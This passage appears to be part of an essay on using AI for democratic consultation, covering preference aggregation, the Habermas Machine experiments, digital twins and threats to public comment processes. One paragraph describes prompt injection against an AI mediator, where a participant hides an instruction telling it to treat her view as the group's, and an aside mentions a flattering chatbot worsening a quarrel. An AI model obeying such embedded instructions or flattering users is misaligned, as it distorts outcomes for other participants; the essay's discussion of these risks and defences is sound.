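More recent theoretical work suggests asking each rater for more than one comparison. With only one each, a population that doesn't care looks the same as one that is bitterly divided. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell them apart under certain conditions. The developer would then have to record which answers came from the same person, so raters would lose some privacy, as QUBE's subscribers did.

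If people disagree about where to eat, they can split up and each go to their first choice of restaurant. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that communities could likewise have their own AI systems, and a company can also adjust one model to each user. But people may then hear less from those who disagree with them, and Halpern and colleagues note calls to limit personalisation for this reason. Separate systems might also come into conflict. A government that needs one system for all its citizens cannot use this approach. Personalisation also doesn't protect third parties, such as the other person in a quarrel that a flattering chatbot has made worse.

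**Support across groups.** A developer can instead require support from every major group, as in the 2023 experiment with Polis. This protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group. Under the 2023 cut-off, a statement that everyone in the first group supported could pass even if 27 per cent of the second group opposed it, all of whom might belong to the same small religion. The rule can also let a few people block something that everyone else wants. If the second group made up a fifth of the participants, about 6 per cent of all participants could do so. On questions that really divide people, every statement may fail until a person or an AI model writes a compromise that both sides accept, and the developer's default stays in place until then.

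### What should no vote decide?

All of these rules assume that preferences are the right thing to combine. Elshtain denied that the good of society is just the sum of what individuals want, and some cases support her. Suppose 90 of 100 people would prefer a chatbot not to explain the beliefs of a religion that the other ten practise. The chatbot would refuse under either a Borda count or a majority vote, but someone who believes in religious freedom would say that the 90 have no right to decide this.

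The Stanford Encyclopedia entry gives a more general example. In one case the state takes a little money from a rich man and gives it to a poor man, and in the other it takes a little from the poor man and gives it to the rich man. Each time, the man who gains is in favour and the man who loses is against. A rule based only on who prefers which outcome has to treat the two cases alike. Telling them apart would require considering something besides preferences, such as equality or rights.

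Ratings can also miss safety risks. People who rate a clear, detailed answer may not know that it would help someone build a weapon, and the possible victims are not among the raters. The jailbreak results show the danger of letting helpfulness compensate for harm within a single score. A separate limit that no amount of helpfulness can outweigh would avoid this. *Position* (2026) argues for putting such a limit ahead of people's combined preferences, but acknowledges that this would rule out a great many things people want.

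Someone must still decide what belongs on the floor. "No help with weapons of mass destruction" is easy to agree on, but people dispute whether "no harm" covers an offensive joke or advice about abortion. Philosophical argument can improve the list, but philosophers disagree too. At the moment developers mostly decide, and a developer that can declare any subject a safety matter can exempt any of its decisions from public input.

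The reply does not show that everything should go to a vote. Ovadya and colleagues note that people often take democracy to include human rights, the rule of law and checks on power, as well as collective decisions. At the highest of their levels, the public would also have a say in where the floor is set. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, argue that AI should not replace the fair and transparent procedures people need to reconcile competing interests and values. Deciding what to protect from ordinary votes requires such a procedure, one slower than a survey, with published reasons and a chance for the people affected to object.

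Many countries protect rights in a similar way, by putting them in a constitution that is harder to amend than an ordinary law. This also makes mistakes harder to correct. For example, a floor written in 2023 on the assumption that a model cannot report a crime would already need amending.

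## Can AI mediators and simulated citizens avoid the old problems?

AI mediators ease one old problem by letting people give their views in their own words and still combining them with thousands of others. They do much less about who takes part or whether officials act on the result. Simulated citizens, which predict people's views instead of collecting them, bring back most of the old problems and add new ones.

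There is a good case for optimism. QUBE's subscribers could only press buttons, and somebody had to listen to every call on Alaska's open phone lines. A large language model can process comments written in ordinary prose, generate clarifying questions, sort thousands of comments by theme, and draft a statement that many of the writers might endorse.

Some governments already use AI this way. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, that AI helped the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, analyse more than 4,000 long written responses about a bitter land-use dispute. He says this would once have been impossible for a city government, which is a slight exaggeration, but reading the responses at ten minutes each would have taken one person about four months.

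### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-tested AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities built to help small groups find common ground. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who reason together under fair conditions will tend towards agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how a group of about five people uses it to discuss a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

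1. Each person privately writes an opinion of between 10 and 200 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, judging by what that person wrote.
4. Software combines the predicted rankings by a fixed voting rule and shows the group the leading candidates.
5. The members rank these themselves, see which one won and privately write criticisms of it.
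6. The first model writes revised statements that take account of the criticisms, and the group votes again.

One question takes about 15 minutes. The members never talk to each other, which prevents anyone from dominating the discussion but also keeps them from getting to know each other. Near-copies of a statement cannot distort the result under the voting rule, which avoids one of the faults of the Borda count.

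The machine therefore runs a simulated election to choose which statements people see. The people then vote on those statements themselves, which is an important safeguard. If the second model mispredicts someone's preferences, the group may miss a statement it would have liked, but members can still mark down anything they dislike.

### What the experiments found

The project involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one experiment with 75 groups of six, one member of each group acted as the mediator and was promised a generous bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent. The machine's statements were slightly longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers allowed for length.

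This is a modest win over human mediators who were not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no reliable difference in how fairly the two sets of statements summarised the opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The machine's main advantage is that it writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes for only five opinions and could not have coped with 500.

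The criticisms in step 5 seem to have helped. Between 64 and 68 per cent of people preferred the revised statement to the first one. They might have preferred it only because they had worked for it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which a version of the machine wrote some of the revised statements without the criticisms, and people ranked those lower.

Groups also became less divided. The researchers measured agreement as the percentage of a group on the larger side of a question minus the percentage on the smaller side, so a group split three to two scores 20 and one split four to one scores 60. The score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to roughly one person changing sides in every five discussions. It did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions, without a mediator. But groups seem to have converged about as much when the human mediator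 wrote the better statement, so the benefit may come from having a mediator of any kind.

A mediator can easily produce agreement by ignoring the people who disagree. The researchers checked for this by measuring how far each group statement leaned towards either side, using software that converts text into numbers. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their views had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

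The team then ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people, chosen to match the British population by age, gender, ethnicity, class and region. The participants discussed nine questions over three weekly sessions, and opinion moved in a consistent direction on five.

| Position | In favour before | In favour after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
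| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence for the last three shifts is weaker, and opinion on Brexit did not change. The assembly had no experts and no fact-finding phase, whereas Televote at least gave its participants a brochure. People therefore changed their minds about asylum after reading statements distilled from what a few other members of the public already thought. The team surveyed people immediately before and after the discussions, so we don't know whether these changes would have lasted longer than those in America in One Room.

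The machine may have caused the shifts by influencing people. The researchers tested whether more people moved towards agreeing with a position when the machine's statements leaned that way more often, and found no statistically significant link. But the estimate was in the direction expected if the machine had influenced people, and the test was too small to rule out a modest effect.

### Criticism of the Habermas Machine

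Some critics object to the goal of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas himself never wanted discussion to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to work out their own positions. Palomo Hernández adds that the choices of training data, target and voting rule each build in a view of what discussion is for. The machine's designers reply that a group statement can record disagreement, and that someone may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

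Lazar and Manuali doubt that the agreement means much. People may approve of a statement because it is vague enough to hide what divides them, and participants in an experiment have little to lose by being reasonable. Politicians usually have plenty of compromises to choose from but reject them because their supporters' interests clash.

They also argue that people accept defeat in a majority vote partly because they can see how it worked. Anyone can recount the votes, but nobody can inspect how a language model arrived at a sentence. This objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, which counts the rankings by a published rule and lets people vote on the result, but it applies fully to any system without that final vote.

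The team that built the machine ran the replications reported in the 2024 paper, and all the paper's groups were small. In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), Tessler, Evans and colleagues accept that a machine looking for a statement that a thousand people would endorse might produce something short and bland. It would also be hard to check whether the statement reflected what those people had written or included opinions the model had invented.

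They suggest solving this by dividing the thousand into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, and finally among the ten clusters. This closely resembles Amitai Etzioni's plan for MINERVA, except that statements rather than delegates pass up through the layers. It also raises the question that his conference calls never tested.

Suppose 20 of the thousand people share a serious worry. If they are scattered at random, about 18 of the 100 tables will have at least one of them, usually only one. If each table's statement leaves out concerns that only one person raised, the worry will probably disappear at the first stage, even though 20 people in a single room would be hard to ignore. One advantage of the layered version is that people could read their own table's statement and see what it left out.

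### Keeping several views, and a trial in Kentucky

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes another method, generative social choice, which replaces the single statement with a slate, a short list of statements that together represent the group's different views. Representation is proportional, so if a slate for 100 people has five statements, any 20 people who broadly agree should get one that suits them. A language model writes new statements and predicts how much each person would like them. Lazar and Manuali report that in a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally.

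On a subject like abortion, a slate of statements is more honest than a compromise nobody believes in. But a legislature given five well-written statements still has to pass one law, so the slate does not settle the issue.

In early 2025, the county around Bowling Green, Kentucky, ran a larger consultation, asking residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people cast about a million votes on some 4,000 suggestions through Polis, the platform used for the public constitution of 2023. Software from Google's Jigsaw unit sorted the suggestions by topic and summarised where people agreed.

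This was a good way to collect 4,000 suggestions, more than any council could have got from an evening meeting. However, the participants selected themselves, so the percentages deserve the same caution as those from a phone-in poll. The county wanted the results to inform its long-term plan for 2050, which is a loose commitment because it sets no date by which officials must accept a suggestion or explain why they won't.

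### Predicting people instead of asking them

Even with an AI mediator, people have to read, write and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this as the remaining limit on such systems and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. The idea goes back to 2018, when the researcher César Hidalgo proposed "augmented democracy". Each citizen would have a digital twin, a model built to predict their views, which could vote on individual policies so that nobody had to choose between two parties' entire programmes. In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) imagines every citizen having a twin that votes on every law, with the citizen able to step in at any time.

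In *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024) tested whether a model could make such predictions. They used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. One pair set curbing tax evasion against privatising more state companies. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants and had the models predict the choices of the other half. In this test, they gave the models only basic facts about each new person, such as age, education, location and political leaning.

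The best model was right 77 per cent of the time and the next three were right 69 or 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models also usually did better than a rule that left-wing people always prefer the left-wing candidate's proposals and conservatives always prefer the other candidate's.

All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than those of conservatives and centrists, and college-educated people's more accurately than everyone else's. This remained true when the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each group. A gap like this can change a result. Suppose 550 conservatives in a town support a proposal and 450 liberals oppose it, and the twins are right about 70 per cent of the conservatives and 80 per cent of the liberals:

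- 385 conservatives' twins correctly vote in favour.
- 90 liberals' twins wrongly vote in favour.
- The proposal loses by 525 votes to 475, although most people want it.

Making twins for a million people would give the same wrong answer, just as taking more calls would not have improved CBS's phone-in poll.

The predictions were more useful for supplementing a small sample. The choices of about 13 people, 5 per cent of the group, accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in the proposals' popularity across the whole group. When the researchers added a model's predictions for some of the others, this rose to about 75 per cent. A government that can afford only a few interviews might reasonably use a model this way, although it would learn more from more interviews.

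### How good are the newer twins?

The Brazilian study used small, long-outdated models and gave them very little information about each person. Later researchers built twins from long interviews or hundreds of survey answers. Because people do not always give the same answer twice, these researchers often report accuracy as a share of people's own consistency. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins in Twin-2K-500, each based on more than 500 answers from one person, were right about 72 per cent of the time. People repeated their own answers about 82 per cent of the time, so the twins reached 88 per cent of human consistency.

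Interviews produced similar results. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from interviews with about 1,000 Americans matched their answers on a standard social survey 83 per cent as well as the people matched their own earlier answers. Adding survey answers to the interviews raised this to 86 per cent. Models given only demographic details reached 74 per cent, so those details accounted for most of the accuracy.

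*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test, made up of 19 new studies with the people behind Twin-2K-500 and their twins. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects that were new to the twins, from politics to privacy. The researchers scored each twin's answer by how close it came to the real person's. If the person answered 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 and the twin answered 6, the twin scored 0.83. They also measured the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's, which shows how well the twins reflected differences between people.

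| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and it answered at random | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing, but a language model answered | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| More than 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Each person spent nearly two and a half hours giving those 500 answers, yet twins built from them were barely more accurate than twins built from 14 demographic facts. The correlation rose, but only to 0.20, which is still weak. The twins' average answers were about as close to the truth as an average from ten real people. If a council can persuade someone to answer questions for two and a half hours, it would do much better to ask about its actual plans.

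This result is a better guide than the interview study to how twins would perform in politics, because people have not yet answered questions about a new proposal. Peng and colleagues also suspect that the well-known surveys used in earlier tests were in the models' training data. Better models may narrow the gap, but the errors Peng and colleagues found would matter a great deal in a vote. The twins relied on stereotypes, represented some groups better than others, and varied less than real people do.

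The same lack of variety appeared in South Korea, where researchers gave simulated citizens profiles based on the census. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that their opinions were often too concentrated and did not reliably reproduce differences between demographic groups. Stafford Beer's national dial would have hidden a country's divisions by showing an average. Simulated citizens can hide them even before any averaging, because too few of them hold unusual views.

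### Changing their minds

Digital twins do worst at predicting how people respond to new information. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) adapted the deliberative poll to test this, giving the same balanced information to people and to simulated partisans and surveying both before and after. The people became less hostile to the other party, while the simulated partisans, which ran on GPT-5.1, became more hostile.

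The Korean researchers built simulated citizens from the profiles of people who had taken part in a 2017 deliberative poll about the Shin-Kori nuclear reactors, then compared them with the real panel. The simulated citizens exchanged arguments and often changed position, but their opinions didn't match the panel's at the start and didn't change in the same way later.

*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found a different fault after simulating 341 people from a study of how beliefs change. The simulated people gave in to others' opinions more easily than the real people had. They may therefore adopt the majority view when real people would resist it, or become firmer in their views when real people would become less firm. A government could not correct for this by shifting every result a few points in the same direction.

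It could discover the error on a new subject only by asking real people about it, which the twins were supposed to make unnecessary. The Korean team suggests using simulated discussions to bring out arguments and perspectives instead. That seems sensible. A Televote team could have run one before printing its brochure to check for missing arguments.

Lazar and Manuali argue that even accurate twins would be a poor substitute for citizens. Twins extrapolate from opinions that people already hold, and give their owners no chance to change their minds by meeting someone who disagrees. A council would also learn little from them that was new. A twin's answers could have included the fact that a particular street in Reading floods every spring only if its owner had already mentioned it, and the owner could have told the council directly.

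Voters have not been keen on being governed by software either. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, reports that an "AI mayor" won 4,013 votes in Tama City, a suburb of Tokyo, in 2018 but only 516 four years later. The AI mayor was one system for everybody rather than a twin for each citizen, but he also thinks language models are not ready for full augmented democracy. For some models, fewer than 70 per cent of predictions stayed the same when he swapped the order of the two options.

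He had more success with political parties. He built models of Swiss members of parliament from their speeches and votes, and had the models of members from the same party deliberate. The models' joint statements often covered more of the party's internal opinions than its official communications did, mainly for left and centre parties. Politicians leave a long public record and have chosen to represent others, so this seems a much better use of the technique than guessing what private citizens think.

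### Slant, floods and ownership

Whoever drafts the statement has a new form of agenda control. QUBE's producers decided which answers people could pick, whereas an AI mediator shapes how people's own answers are described. Tessler and Evans's team warns that language models can be less accurate at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English, so articulate participants could have more influence without anyone intending it.

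Summaries of public comments carry a similar risk. Weinberg imagines a city that receives 10,000 comments on a transit plan, of which 200 are about its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A summary might list these under "community impact", and the council would never learn which community was meant. Lazar and Manuali cite a test on public comments to an American government agency in which the models introduced small but significant changes in meaning. That test was in 2023, and today's models handle long texts much better. But better summaries are also more convincing, and officials without time to read 10,000 comments will rarely notice what was left out.

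Participants may also try to cheat. In a prompt injection, someone hides an instruction to the model in text that it is supposed to summarise. For example, a person discussing the voting age could add a sentence to her opinion telling the mediator to treat her view as the group's. Gudiño-Rosero simulated such attacks with data from a 2023 British experiment and found that their success depended on how opinion was divided and on the attacker's style of argument. Combining filtering with extra training made the models more resistant. Beer's fifteen friends learned to rig his dials during a single lecture, so organisers should expect people with a real interest in the outcome to try to manipulate an AI mediator.

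An easier way to cheat is to send in more comments. Suppose 2,000 residents write to a council about a new road and 900 of them, or 45 per cent, support it. A construction company then uses a language model to write 500 more letters of support, each with its own story and spelling mistakes. Support rises to 1,400 out of 2,500, or 56 per cent. Staff could spot 500 copies of the same letter, but a summary of the varied letters would show broad support from many kinds of people.

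A council could check that each letter comes from a resident and count each resident only once. That would stop the company from inventing people, but it could still get real residents to send letters it had written. Inviting a random sample of residents would protect the council better, because the company could not choose who was in it. Pollsters have long used random sampling, and although it is expensive, it is more valuable when text is easy to produce.

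Who owns the model also matters. Weinberg points out that a few private companies control most of the tools, and any of them can change its software or terms, or stop offering the service, as QUBE's owner did. A company may also have an interest in the result, as CNN and QUBE did in their poll on cable and privacy. An AI company would have a similar interest if it used its own model to summarise public comments on regulating AI. Open-source software such as Polis reduces the dependence on these companies, although somebody still has to pay to run it.

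Ownership would matter more with twins, because each one would hold a far more detailed record of a citizen's political opinions than QUBE's computer did. Lavi replies that generals and banks protect their secrets, and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. Neither point does much to reassure someone whose employer or government would like to know how she votes. Lavi is more candid about power, admitting that leaders would have to set up the system and then give up their authority to it.

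### Is faster better?

Two recent works use the same example to reach almost opposite conclusions. Tessler, Evans and their colleagues open their 2026 paper with the reform of America's rules for allocating donated kidneys, in which patients, doctors and others affected argued over who should get a kidney first. They consider the result a success whose only serious fault was taking 20 years, and ask whether AI could make such consultations quicker.

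An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute says the debate lasted ten years and that this was part of why it worked. The patients, donor families and doctors had different interests and had to keep dealing with one another. They gradually came to see themselves as a group with a shared problem, and most could accept a compromise that nobody loved. The essay calls such groups publics. It argues that research on AI and democracy pays too much attention to randomly chosen strangers who deliberate once and go home.

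Its other example is ISAIAH, a coalition in Minnesota that includes churches, mosques, childcare centres and rural groups. Its organisers meet for four hours every other Monday. When the Supreme Court overturned the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, some members were furious and others approved, but the coalition held together. The next year it helped pass a large package of social legislation through a state Senate with a one-seat majority. A machine could probably have drafted a statement on abortion that most members would endorse, but that statement is much less likely to have kept them working together.

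The Knight essay is right about decisions that people will have to defend for years against those who lost, but most consultations are not like that. A city with 4,000 letters about land use needs to understand them before next month's vote, and a good summary would help. The essay also acknowledges that something like the Habermas Machine might help lasting groups find what they have in common.

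Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal decisions and settle clashes of interest by a simple method, such as a majority vote with protection for basic rights. They see more promise in using models to help citizens find information, understand official documents and avoid the worst of social media, so that people are better prepared to vote.

Weinberg is more hopeful about formal consultations. He thinks the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but governments lack the staff, purchasing rules and audits to control them. He wants organisers to show participants how the software classified their comments, and to let them correct a summary before it goes to officials. He would also ban any tool from public use if independent tests showed that it lost more minority opinions than human summarisers do. These proposals are practical, and the first two would cost very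 little.

He also suggests using AI to track what happens to recommendations. Joan Font's team had to trace hundreds of Spanish proposals to find this out, and software could produce a similar record for every consultation. This would make it harder for a mayor to bury a result he disliked, as Honolulu's did in 1980, but the mayor would have to agree to the tracking before he knew the result.
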